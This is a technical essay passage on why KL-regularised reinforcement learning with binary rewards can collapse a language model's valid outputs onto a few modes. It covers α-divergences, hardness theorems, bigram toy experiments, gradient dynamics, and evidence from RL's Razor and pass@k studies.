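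Throughout, p* scores higher than both the lopsided policy and the near-copy. A mixture of 0.98 p* and 0.02 p⁻, which keeps the right proportions, also beats the lopsided policy at every β, because it has the same validity and a divergence of only 0.60 nats. The lopsided policy overtakes the near-copy only because the near-copy is less valid. The comparison shows which policy scores higher if good proportions are available only at lower validity, but not whether a trainer ever faces that choice.

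### The same trade-off in α-divergences

Another way to avoid the infinity is to keep p* as the target and change the divergence. The α-divergences are a family of f-divergences that run continuously from forward KL to reverse KL. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π ‖ p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

As α goes to 0, this approaches the forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), and as α goes to 1, it approaches the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p). For α between 0 and 1, it is always finite, even when p gives some outputs zero probability, because those outputs drop out of the sum.

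Kruszewski and colleagues prove that when the target is p*, the divergence splits into two parts. Only valid outputs contribute to the sum, and on these π(y) = μπ⁺(y), so we can take a factor of μ^α outside it. Rearranging gives

D_α(π ‖ p*) = (1 − μ^α) / (α(1 − α)) + μ^α D_α(π⁺ ‖ p*)

The first part, the leakage penalty, depends only on how much probability leaks onto invalid outputs. The second, the shape divergence, measures the proportions among valid ones.

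Near α = 1, the leakage penalty is about (1 − μ)/(1 − α), and the shape term is close to μ KL(π⁺ ‖ p*), the same term as in KL-control. So 1 − α plays the role of β, and an α of 0.999 trades validity against shape at about the same rate as a β of 0.001. When α is close enough to 1, minimising the divergence ranks any fixed set of policies by validity first, as plain REINFORCE does. As α goes to 0, the sum becomes log(1/μ) + KL(p* ‖ π⁺). A policy that is wrong half the time but whose valid outputs match the proportions of p* then has a divergence of 0.69, while a policy that always gives the same valid output has an infinite one.

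Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the change with three outputs, of which the middle one is invalid, and the target p = (0.5, 0, 0.5). They compare the base model, which is almost uniform, with two more concentrated policies that are each valid 90 per cent of the time. Applying their formula to the three policies gives these leakage and shape terms, in that order:

| Policy | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
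|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 + 0 | 0.75 + 0 | 3.47 + 0 | 34.07 + 0 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.11 + 0.46 | 0.21 + 0.37 | 1.01 + 0.32 | 10.01 + 0.31 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 0.11 + 1.56 | 0.21 + 0.84 | 1.01 + 0.61 | 10.01 + 0.57 |

(Their printed totals for the last policy are higher than the formula gives at some values of α, for example 1.78 instead of 1.61 at α = 0.9, but the order of the policies is the same.)

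At α → 0 the base model is the best of the three, even though it is wrong a third of the time. It has fallen behind (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) by α = 0.5, and by α = 0.7 it is also behind (0.01, 0.10, 0.89), which almost never produces one of the two valid outputs. Between α = 0.7 and α = 0.99 the shape terms barely change, while the leakage terms grow about tenfold between α = 0.9 and α = 0.99. All three divergences go to infinity as α approaches 1, but the order settles long before that, so the bias towards validity builds up gradually while every divergence is still finite.

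### Does the infinity cause collapse?

Dymetman calls the failure of reverse KL to target p* "a structural impossibility, not a matter of degree", since no choice of β makes KL(π ‖ p*) finite for a language model. This is correct about KL(π ‖ p*). Dymetman also says that the impossibility has concrete consequences, including mode collapse when the model cannot represent p*. That inference is weaker, because KL-control minimises KL(π ‖ p_β), not KL(π ‖ p*). KL(π ‖ p_β) is finite for any policy a trainer would compare, and its unique minimum is very close to p* when β is small. With an unrestricted policy and perfect optimisation, lowering β brings the result closer to p*, although KL(π ‖ p*) stays infinite throughout.

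Collapse therefore needs a further premise, about either the optimiser or the model.

When β is small, even a small optimisation error can leave the policy far from p_β. A policy whose score is δ below the maximum has KL(π ‖ p_β) = δ/β, so by Pinsker's inequality its total variation distance from p_β is at most √(δ/(2β)). Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 with this bound requires a score within 0.02β of the maximum, which is 0.002 at β = 0.1 but only 0.00002 at β = 0.001. A policy trained to a looser tolerance may still end up near p*, but its score no longer guarantees that.

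Dymetman reports collapse of this kind in a small model that could represent p* exactly. Gradient ascent on J_β at small β, starting from the base model, moved towards a point mass because the early gradient for validity was so steep. The collapse was much milder when training started from a solution found at a moderate β. J_β is strictly concave as a function of the distribution, and this model could represent every full-support distribution over its outputs, so the gradient vanishes only at p_β. A run that ends near a point mass has therefore stalled where J_β is nearly flat, as with the five-output policy above, and has not reached another optimum.

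Restricting which distributions a model can represent can change the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show this with a two-peaked target. When they fitted a single Gaussian to it, minimizing reverse KL put the Gaussian on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spread it over both. When they gave the model a separate probability for every outcome, minimizing either divergence recovered the whole target. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe the first case, in which no available distribution matches the target.

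The same problem can arise with a binary reward if the language model is restricted. Suppose the base model uses two methods equally often, one of which succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. Filtering out the failures gives p*, in which the methods appear 51 and 49 per cent of the time. Suppose also that training can change how often the model uses each method but cannot make either one more reliable. The methods then act like two outputs with rewards of 0.95 and 0.90, and at β = 0.001 the optimum multiplies the odds of using the better method by e^50.

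The weaker method still gets almost no probability when the penalty is reversed. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the penalty KL(a ‖ π), all strategies other than the best one together get at most β(1 − s)/Δ of the probability, where s is the best strategy's share in the base model and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between it and any other. In this example the bound is 1 per cent. Under either penalty, a five-point gap in reliability is enough to make a model that cannot filter out its own failures collapse almost completely onto the best strategy, even though the target is nearly even.

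## When the model cannot represent the filtered distribution

The model in the last example could choose between two methods but could not remove either method's failures, so no setting of its parameters reproduced p*. This is misspecification, and Dymetman argues that it turns a small β into a cause of mode collapse:

1. p* may lie outside the set of distributions that the model can represent.
2. Near-point masses on single valid outputs lie inside that set, because the model only has to memorise one token at each position.
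3. At small β, the objective rewards validity above everything else.
4. Training therefore drifts towards policies concentrated on a few valid outputs, and on fewer as β falls.

Dymetman calls the conclusion a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The claim about small β follows from the KL penalty of β per nat. Theorems support the claim about p*, although they concern worst cases. The final step needs another assumption, which Dymetman's toy experiment helps to identify.

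### Anticipating a valid ending

The next-token rule for p* multiplies the base probability of each token t by c(st)/c(s), the chance of a valid ending after the token divided by the chance before it. Filtering therefore changes the token probabilities from the first token onward. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter that rejects every text containing the word "malaria". The opening "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" is less likely under p* than under the base model, although it contains nothing forbidden.

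They also tested a sampler that enforces the constraint only at the last token. The base model, Gemma-2B, wrote texts of 30 tokens, and the verifier accepted the roughly 0.23 per cent that contained "amazing". The sampler ran the base model as usual and forced "amazing" into the last position if the word had not yet appeared. Its outputs were always valid, but the forward KL from p* to the sampler was 6.06, barely below the base model's log(1/0.0023), or 6.07. Across texts from p*, the word appears at all positions, and the sampler gives nearly all of these texts the same low probability as the base model does.

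The sum over continuations that defines c(s) has far too many terms to compute directly. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens to go, the sum for that probability has about 10⁹⁴ terms.

Exact sampling from p* is feasible with some base models, such as n-gram models, when the constraint is as simple as requiring a word. An n-gram model uses only the last few tokens to predict the next one, so a program can work backwards from the end and compute the chance of a valid ending once for each recent context, not once for each text. Kim and colleagues explain this, as do Pachet and Roy (2026) in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*. A transformer's predictions can depend on the whole preceding text, so there are too many contexts to do this calculation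 for each one.

### What the hardness results establish

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no shortcut exists in general. They used satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking a given assignment is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists.

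Suppose the prompt is a formula, the base model gives every assignment equal probability, and the verifier accepts the assignments that make the formula true. From any formula φ, we can build a new one with an extra variable in front, which says "either all variables are 0, or the first is 1 and the rest satisfy φ". The all-zeros assignment always satisfies the new formula, and some assignment beginning with 1 satisfies it exactly when φ is satisfiable. If a model matched p* on the new formula, we could therefore tell from its first-token probabilities whether φ is satisfiable.

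Standard autoregressive models do only a polynomial amount of work per token. Lin and colleagues conclude that no such model can match the distribution at all lengths, however much data and computation went into its training, unless the size of its parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. In general, such a model cannot even approximate the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. This assumes that no polynomial-time program can solve satisfiability, even with a polynomial-sized table of precomputed hints. Trained parameters play the role of that table here. Kim and colleagues restate the result for a base model and a verifier, assuming only that P ≠ NP. Pachet and Roy show that the problem can be hard even when the constraint is trivial. For some base models, computing the probability that an output has exactly a given length is at least as hard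 as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

The construction with the extra variable also supports Dymetman's contrast between p* and point masses. The all-zeros answer is easy to produce and always valid, but whenever φ is satisfiable, p* puts at least half its probability on answers beginning with 1. A model that cannot solve satisfiability can therefore give only valid answers to these prompts, but it cannot be close to p* on all of them.

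On other prompts, a collapsed policy is no easier to represent than p*. If the prompt is φ itself, the policy has to find at least one valid answer for every satisfiable formula, which is as hard as deciding satisfiability. A model can memorise one sequence of tokens for a single prompt, but to handle new problems it needs a way to solve them.

These theorems imply little about any particular transformer, because they concern what happens as texts grow longer. For texts up to a fixed length, a large enough table can store any distribution. Lin and colleagues don't know whether the problem arises for most sets of strings that can be checked efficiently, or only for specially built ones. They also show that a model can avoid these limits by generating hidden text before the text that counts. A reasoning model's working looks similar, but it comes after the prompt, so working of polynomial length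 adds only polynomial computation, which lets the model anticipate more but doesn't remove the worst case.

Nobody has measured how misspecified large transformers are on the tasks developers train them for. Kim and colleagues trained Gemma-2B towards p* until about 42 per cent of its texts contained "amazing", but the shortfall from 100 per cent could come from limited training as well as from limits on what the model can represent.

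### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. An output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens are equal, so nine are valid. The base model conditions each token on all earlier ones, using mildly uneven random probabilities, and produces a valid sequence about 35 per cent of the time.

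The policy is a bigram model, so its third token depends on the second but not on the first. It therefore cannot represent p*, in which the third token always copies the first. Dymetman maximised J_β over the policy's 21 scores for a range of β, with exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.1 and 8,000 steps. Each run started from a bigram version of the base model, since the bigram class cannot represent the base model exactly either.

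| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

As 1/β rose, validity went to about 1 and entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes the loss of failed outputs, which is successful learning, from concentration among the correct ones, and counts only the second as collapse. In this example p* has an entropy of about 2.0, so roughly the first 1.1 nats of the fall are harmless, because perfect filtering would also remove them. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of sequences, about 7.4 for p* and 1.04 for the final policy.

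The total variation distance from p* first fell, while the policy was shedding invalid outputs, and then rose and settled near 0.67. Dymetman looked for better policies in the same bigram class by minimising other distances to p* directly:

| Policy | Validity rate | Total variation from p* | Forward KL from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (not a bigram) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Bigram with the lowest forward KL | 0.39 | at least 0.61 | 1.02 |
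| Bigram with the lowest total variation found | at least 0.63 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Bigram trained with KL-control, small β | about 1 | 0.67 | 6.3 |

(The base model's distances follow from its validity rate, and the two lower bounds hold because total variation is at least the difference in validity from p*.)

The pattern held for eight random base models, whose validity rates ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. At β = 0.02, the trained policies averaged 0.996 in validity, 0.70 in total variation distance and 5.86 in forward KL. Their entropy averaged 0.23 with a spread of 0.27, which suggests that some runs kept more than one sequence. The bigrams with the lowest forward KL averaged 0.95 on that measure but were valid only 43 per cent of the time. The lowest total variation distances that Dymetman could find averaged 0.36.

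### How much of the collapse the bigram class explains

Dymetman reads these results as KL-control driving the policy away from much better approximations. The comparison with the forward-KL optimum is weaker than it looks. That policy is barely more valid than the base model, so a user who wants correct answers would gain almost nothing from it. It is also barely closer to p* in forward KL, and its total variation distance of at least 0.61 is not much better than 0.67. The policy at a distance of 0.37 is a stronger alternative, although it too may be wrong up to 37 per cent of the time.

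The bigram class forces this choice because the last token depends only on the middle one. The first and last tokens can match every time only if the middle token determines both. A bigram policy that produces only valid sequences can therefore produce at most three of the nine, one for each middle token. If it instead spreads the first and last tokens evenly, they match only a third of the time.

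Misspecification explains why training at small β loses at least six valid sequences, but not why it loses eight. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 together have about 51 per cent probability under p*, and a bigram model can come arbitrarily close to p* conditioned on these three by copying the previous token at each step. That policy is fully valid, and its KL divergence from the base model is lower than that of a point mass on 000, so it scores higher at every β above zero.

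In the published figures, the final policy is almost a point mass on 000 and its distance from p* is 0.67, so p* gives 000 a probability of about 0.33. At β = 0.1, the policy on three sequences then scores about 0.83, while a policy with 97 per cent of its probability on 000 can score at most about 0.80. The run at β = 0.1 therefore missed a better policy in its own class.

The run at β = 0.2 had already come close to that policy. Of the probability it put on the three sequences, 65 per cent was on 000, the same share as under p*. The runs at smaller β started again from the base model and never reached that policy. Full validity in this class accounts for at most 0.49 of the final distance of 0.67, and the loss of 111 and 222 accounts for the rest, at least 0.18.

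A local optimum may have contributed. At β = 0.1 the next most likely sequences were 020 and 010, so the policy had learned to end in 0 after any middle token. To produce a valid sequence that starts with 1, it would then have to change both the first and last tokens, because changing only one gives an invalid sequence. But 010 and 020 are also valid, and the policy could reach them by changing only the middle token, so their low probabilities suggest that the run had also stalled.

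As β goes to zero, the best policies in any restricted class approach the highest validity the class allows. If several policies tie for it, they approach the one closest to the base model. Dymetman's argument therefore depends on the assumption that the more varied policies in the class are also less valid. This holds for the model with two methods, where the optimal policy abandons the weaker method. In the bigram class, it holds only when there are more than three sequences. For a large language model, it depends on how much validity the model would have to give up to keep its other methods, which the hardness theorems don't establish.

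### Collapse without misspecification

The small unrestricted model that collapsed in the previous section comes from a variant of this experiment. It uses a trigram policy, whose third token depends on both earlier ones. This policy can represent every full-support distribution over the 27 sequences, so it can come arbitrarily close to p*. Dymetman calls its collapse an optimisation gap and gives no figures for it. The collapse makes the bigram result harder to interpret, because the same failure could explain the bigram policy's last step from three sequences to one. Starting a bigram run from a solution found at a moderate β would help to separate optimisation failure from the bigram policy's limited capacity, but Dymetman reports such warm starts only for the trigram.

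A stall like the trigram's can last a very long time without being permanent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulated a single choice among several actions with different rewards. From a bad starting point, plain gradient ascent spent about eight million steps near a point mass on an inferior action before it escaped. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.2, it converged much faster. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves for a much broader class of problems that, under an idealised, continuous version of gradient ascent, the gap to the regularised optimum shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the starting point.

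These results are relevant to KL-control because, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows, a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a shift in the rewards. But they guarantee only eventual convergence. At β = 0.01 the regularisation is twenty times weaker than in the simulation, and a training run may end before it converges.

How badly a run stalls depends on the kind of gradient step. An ordinary step changes each output's score in proportion to the output's current probability, so the scores of common valid outputs rise while those of rare ones barely change. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring a step's size by how much it changes the distribution rather than the scores. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) analyse the natural gradient for binary rewards, a KL penalty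 and one score per output. They show that, with exact gradients, the scores move in a straight line towards the optimum.

If training starts at the base model, has learning rate η and uses no momentum, their result implies that after t steps the score of every valid output has risen, relative to the invalid ones, by

(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) / β

Each step raises the probabilities of all valid outputs by the same factor, so they keep the base model's proportions. The policy is always a tilted distribution, and only its effective β changes. With β = 0.01 and η = 1, the policy is the optimum for β ≈ 0.10 after 10 steps and for β ≈ 0.016 after 100. In effect, the natural gradient carries out Dymetman's warm start automatically, passing through the solutions for larger β before those for smaller β.

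The result is weaker in practice because trainers estimate gradients from samples. The sampled natural gradient divides each reward by the output's probability, so a rare valid output has no effect until it is sampled, and then it causes a huge jump. The exact result still shows that a small β need not cause collapse when the policy can represent every tilted distribution.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes collapse in language models to continued updates on problems that the model already solves, which is another explanation that does not require misspecification.

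## Which optimum training reaches without a KL penalty

Many recent training recipes set β to zero. Dymetman cites two from 2025, the GRPO variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, whose developers argued that the KL penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. When β is zero, every fully valid policy scores 1, so the starting point and the update rule, rather than the objective, determine which of them a run approaches. In a model with one adjustable score per output and exact gradients, one standard update rule moves the base model toward p*, while another moves the same base model toward a point mass.

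### Two update rules and their limits

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) writes out both rules for a policy of this kind. That paper studies rewards for agreement among a model's own answers, but the rules hold for any reward. With a binary reward they give these rates of change:

| | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a valid output y | 1 − μ | π(y)(1 − μ) |
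| Score of an invalid output y | −μ | −π(y)μ |
| Log-ratio of two valid outputs | 0 | (π(y₁) − π(y₂))(1 − μ) |
| Limit, starting from the base model | p* | Point mass on the likeliest valid output |

Without a penalty, the natural gradient still takes the policy through the tilted distributions, but it no longer stops at a fixed β. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the policy at time t is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. This is a case of a general result that Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024) give in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* and credit to earlier work on convex optimisation. At time t, the unpenalised flow is at the optimum of the problem with a KL penalty of weight 1/t towards the starting point. If several optima tie, the flow converges to the one closest to the start in KL divergence, and they add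 a proof that it does so exponentially fast.

The result also holds for a policy that works token by token, if it has a separate score for every token after every possible prefix. The natural gradient then raises each token's score in proportion to the probability that the current policy will produce a valid output after choosing that token. As 1/β grows, the next-token scores of p_β change at exactly this rate, so the policy again passes through the tilted distributions. For decision problems with discounted rewards, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the natural policy gradient converges to an optimal policy of maximum entropy, in a generalised sense. A bias towards high entropy helps variety only if training starts from a varied policy, because training from a lopsided base model leads to an equally lopsided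 p*.

The ordinary gradient multiplies each update by the output's current probability, so the log-ratio of a likelier valid output's probability to a less likely one's grows. It would level off if the factor 1 − μ shrank fast enough, but that factor shrinks only about as fast as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the log-ratio does too.

The training dynamics also have an exact solution. Let w(y) be the exponential of y's score. The natural gradient multiplies w by the same factor for every valid output, whereas the ordinary gradient subtracts the same amount from each valid output's 1/w. The most likely valid output starts with the smallest 1/w, so its 1/w approaches zero while 1/w for the other valid outputs levels off above zero. In the five-output example, y₂ is the most likely valid output, so its w grows without limit, while the w of y₁ never grows by more than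 a factor of 1.83.

Collapse is slow, though. Solving the equations for this example gives:

| Share of y₂ among valid outputs | Validity rate | Time, ordinary gradient | Time, idealised GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 93% | 21 | 8 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 370 | 37 |
| 99% | 99.994% | 11,700 | 190 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary gradient needs about 117,000 steps to reach the last row. GRPO without clipping and with large groups follows the same path, because for a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation only changes the speed. Late in training, this division greatly enlarges updates that would otherwise have almost vanished. The last two rows also fit the overtraining explanation, because most of the concentration happens after the model has practically solved the prompt.

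Lochab and colleagues prove a one-step version of this result for GRPO. The expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, and they conclude that the divergence accelerates. Their formula treats the weight on correct samples as a constant, but it falls as validity rises. In the five-output example, under the ordinary gradient, the growth rate of the log-ratio of y₂ to y₃ starts at 0.020, peaks at about 0.026 and then declines, so the divergence accelerates only briefly.

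They also show that in a toy problem with three equally likely correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one. With exact gradients, equally likely valid outputs would stay equally likely. But a finite batch rarely contains them in equal numbers, so the update makes their probabilities unequal, and the next batch is sampled from those unequal probabilities.

A language model doesn't have a separate score for every output, so an update that favours one proof also affects similar proofs. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, give a form of the gradient that holds for any network:

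∇μ = μ(1 − μ)(g⁺ − g⁻)

Here g⁺ is the average of ∇ log π over the policy's valid outputs, and g⁻ is the same average over its invalid ones. Common valid outputs dominate g⁺ because they make up most of the average. Whether rare ones fall behind depends on how much they share with the common ones, and there is no general formula for this. Suk and Duan's own results are about whether validity reaches 1 at all. They construct a case where every update points in a good direction, but validity falls to zero because the steps are too large.

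### Filtering and refitting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning prefers solutions close to the base model even without a penalty. Their theory describes training on a binary reward as two alternating steps:

1. Filter: condition the current policy π_t on validity, which gives a distribution q_t.
2. Refit: choose the policy π in the model class Π that minimises KL(q_t ‖ π).

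They prove that policy gradient is equivalent to this procedure for any finite set of outputs and any class Π. They also prove that the procedure converges to the fully valid policy in Π that is closest to the starting policy, π₀, in KL(π ‖ π₀). If Π contains every distribution, that policy is p*. The convergence result requires Π to be an exponential family (roughly, a class whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from normalisation) whose members have full support, and to contain a fully valid policy. The refit must also be exact, or its errors must have a finite sum.

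The claimed equivalence is too strong. In *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) had already described REINFORCE in terms of filtering and refitting, but they pointed out that it takes only one gradient step towards the filtered policy before filtering again. Completing the refit each time is a different algorithm. For the unrestricted five-output model, a complete refit reaches p* in the first round, while taking one ordinary gradient step per round from the same starting point leads towards the point mass on y₂.

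The condition on the errors explains the difference. A policy with validity rate μ has a KL divergence of at least 1 − μ from any fully valid distribution, so each step falls short of a perfect refit by at least that much. Under the ordinary gradient, 1 − μ shrinks like 1/t, and the errors sum to infinity. Under the natural gradient, it shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite and the policy converges to p*. The proposition therefore covers the natural gradient in this model but not the ordinary gradient, which is the subject of the paper's argument.

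Two of the other assumptions contradict each other if even one output is invalid, because a policy with full support gives that output some probability and so can't be fully valid. The result can therefore only be about limits. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a different gap: neural networks are not in general exponential families, so they may miss the closest solution.

The requirement that Π contain a fully valid policy affects where training ends up. Filtering and refitting stops at p* if the model can fit p* in one round, because no failures remain to filter out. A model that can't remove its failures gets the same correction every round, and the effect compounds. In the earlier example, the model can only choose between a method that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Even with perfect refitting, each round multiplies the odds of the better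 method by 0.95/0.90, so from equal use they reach about 220 to 1 after 100 rounds.

### What the forgetting experiments measured

The experiments in *RL's Razor* are stronger than its theory. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning on a binary reward, with no KL penalty, against supervised training on written solutions, using dozens of settings for each. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old performance, while the supervised ones lost much of it, especially after training on mathematics.

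*RL's Razor* looks for what predicts forgetting in a smaller task, ParityMNIST, that can be trained to convergence. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so five of the ten possible labels are correct for each image. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting was measured by how much of that skill it lost. KL(π₀ ‖ π), computed only on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whichever training method was used. The R² was 0.93 for the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), 0.80 for total variation, and at most 0.58 for any measure of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, the R² of KL(π₀ ‖ π) was 0.71.

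Shenfeld and colleagues then constructed an "oracle" set of labels for supervised training, meant to be fully valid and as close as possible to the original network. A network trained on these labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The appendix defines the oracle as the valid distribution q that minimises KL(π₀ ‖ q). Taken literally, this has no solution when π₀ gives some probability to wrong labels, because the divergence is then infinite for every valid q. Dropping the infinite terms and minimising the rest gives q proportional to π₀ on the valid labels, which is p*. Minimising KL(q ‖ π₀) also gives p*. So the oracle was the filtered distribution under either reading, and its advantage suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached p*, even in a task this small.

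ParityMNIST is also an easy test of whether training preserves variety. The pretraining labels were drawn evenly from all digits of the right parity, so the valid labels should have started with similar probabilities. In that case the ordinary gradient pushes their probabilities apart only slowly. A base model that strongly favoured one valid label would be a harder test.

Another experiment suggests that the difference in forgetting comes from the source of the training data. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that ignores wrong answers, and with two methods that learn from fixed data, one of which also used wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that sampled from the model itself stayed closer to the base model than the two that used fixed data. Whether a method used wrong answers made little difference. In ParityMNIST,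 supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

### Evidence of narrowing

Other experiments find that reinforcement learning loses solutions that the base model had. Dymetman cites Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that pass@k at large k sometimes falls below the base model's. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace such a crossing in detail. These are the differences from the base model, in percentage points, for GRPO and for their own method:

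| Attempts allowed | 1 | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +10.3 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Differential smoothing | +12.7 | +9.8 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

GRPO falls behind the base model only after more than 2,000 attempts. Few users will make that many attempts, but this shows that some problems became harder for the trained model to solve. As with the AIME results earlier, part of this loss may come from the trained model guessing less.

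Gai and colleagues explain the narrowing by two biases, which they derive for KL-control with a positive β. One, which they call reinforcement bias, is that a correct output gains probability in proportion to its probability under the base model. That alone doesn't reduce variety among correct outputs, because it leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged.

Their other bias, selection bias, does reduce variety. In their model, the trainer draws a finite set of samples from the base model, rewards only the correct outputs in that set and treats every other output as wrong. With eight draws in the five-output example, y₂ turns up at least once 86 per cent of the time, y₃ 80 per cent and y₁ only 57 per cent. If y₁ is missing and β is 0.1, the optimum lowers its probability relative to the valid outputs that were drawn by a factor of about 22,000. Actual training draws new samples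 at every step, so missing an output in one batch does less damage. But an output that becomes rare early on will be missing from many later batches too.

Differential smoothing counters this by giving correct samples a bonus and wrong samples a penalty, both of which are larger for less probable samples. Treating the two groups differently helps because a general entropy bonus also spreads probability over wrong answers. Gai and colleagues found that a general entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9 per cent on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 correct solutions, but raised it by 3.4 per cent on an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7 correct solutions.

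Lochab and colleagues tested a similar remedy at β = 0. They added a term to GRPO that gives more weight to less probable correct samples, and trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points over plain GRPO, while pass@1 changed by between −2.0 and +0.2 points. Two of the three models gained this coverage with almost no loss of accuracy, so for them at least, most of the narrowing under GRPO was unnecessary.

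### Close to the base model but less varied

These results are compatible with *RL's Razor*, because a policy can lose most of its variety and still be closer to the base model than a policy trained on someone else's solutions. In the five-output example, reinforcement learning with the ordinary gradient collapses completely to the point mass on y₂, which is 1.51 nats from the base model in KL(π ‖ a). Supervised training on a data set in which every answer is y₁ ends farther away, at 2.30 nats, as *RL's Razor* would predict. The collapsed policy is still farther from the base model than p*, which is only 0.69 nats away.

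The difference can be far larger for long texts. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues trained their supervised models on one solution per problem from DeepSeek-R1, a different and much larger model. If imitating its style adds 0.1 nats of divergence per token, a 500-token solution adds 50 nats. A policy that drops the methods behind 99 per cent of the base model's valid outputs, but keeps the base model's wording for the remaining 1 per cent, adds only 4.6 nats in total.

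Shenfeld and colleagues mostly tracked the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is more sensitive to omissions. Even so, if a method that accounts for 10 per cent of the base model's outputs becomes a thousand times rarer, and the other outputs gain its lost probability in proportion, the divergence rises by only about 0.6 nats. Their benchmarks tested whether the model could still do other tasks, not how many different correct solutions it could produce on the new one. Their results are good evidence that training on a model's own samples protects its other abilities, but weak evidence that training ends near p*.

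### Random rewards

Heuristics in the algorithm can also push a policy in a direction that the reward does not favour. Training on random rewards isolates this effect. If the reward is independent of the output, every policy has the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero everywhere and any systematic change must come from the algorithm.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms, after earlier work had reported that GRPO with random rewards could improve a model's mathematics. Two of the four were RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other samples as its baseline, and REBEL, which approximates the natural gradient by regression. Performance under both stayed flat with random rewards and improved only with real ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably even with random rewards, and the direction of the change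 under GRPO varied with the random seed.

The next experiment replaced the language model with a choice between two actions that had equal expected rewards. REINFORCE favoured neither action, while GRPO drifted towards whichever was initially more probable.

Oertell and colleagues attribute this to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation, of which clipping is the likelier cause. When rewards are independent of the outputs, standardising them within a group gives every output an average weight of zero, so normalisation doesn't favour any of them. Clipping, however, treats common and rare outputs differently. With the usual limit of 20 per cent per update, an output with a probability of 0.1 stops being reinforced once its probability reaches 0.12. For an output with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it never applies. DAPO raised the upper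 limit, and Gai and colleagues followed by setting it at 25 per cent, which lets the probability of rare outputs rise slightly more in each update.

An unbiased algorithm can still lose variety through noise. With two equally good actions, REINFORCE leaves the log-odds between them unchanged on average, but each sample moves them slightly one way or the other, and over a single run they can drift far towards one action. The same drift affects two equally likely valid outputs whenever their shared advantage isn't zero. For a given value of t, halving the learning rate roughly halves the variance of this drift, and larger batches also reduce it.

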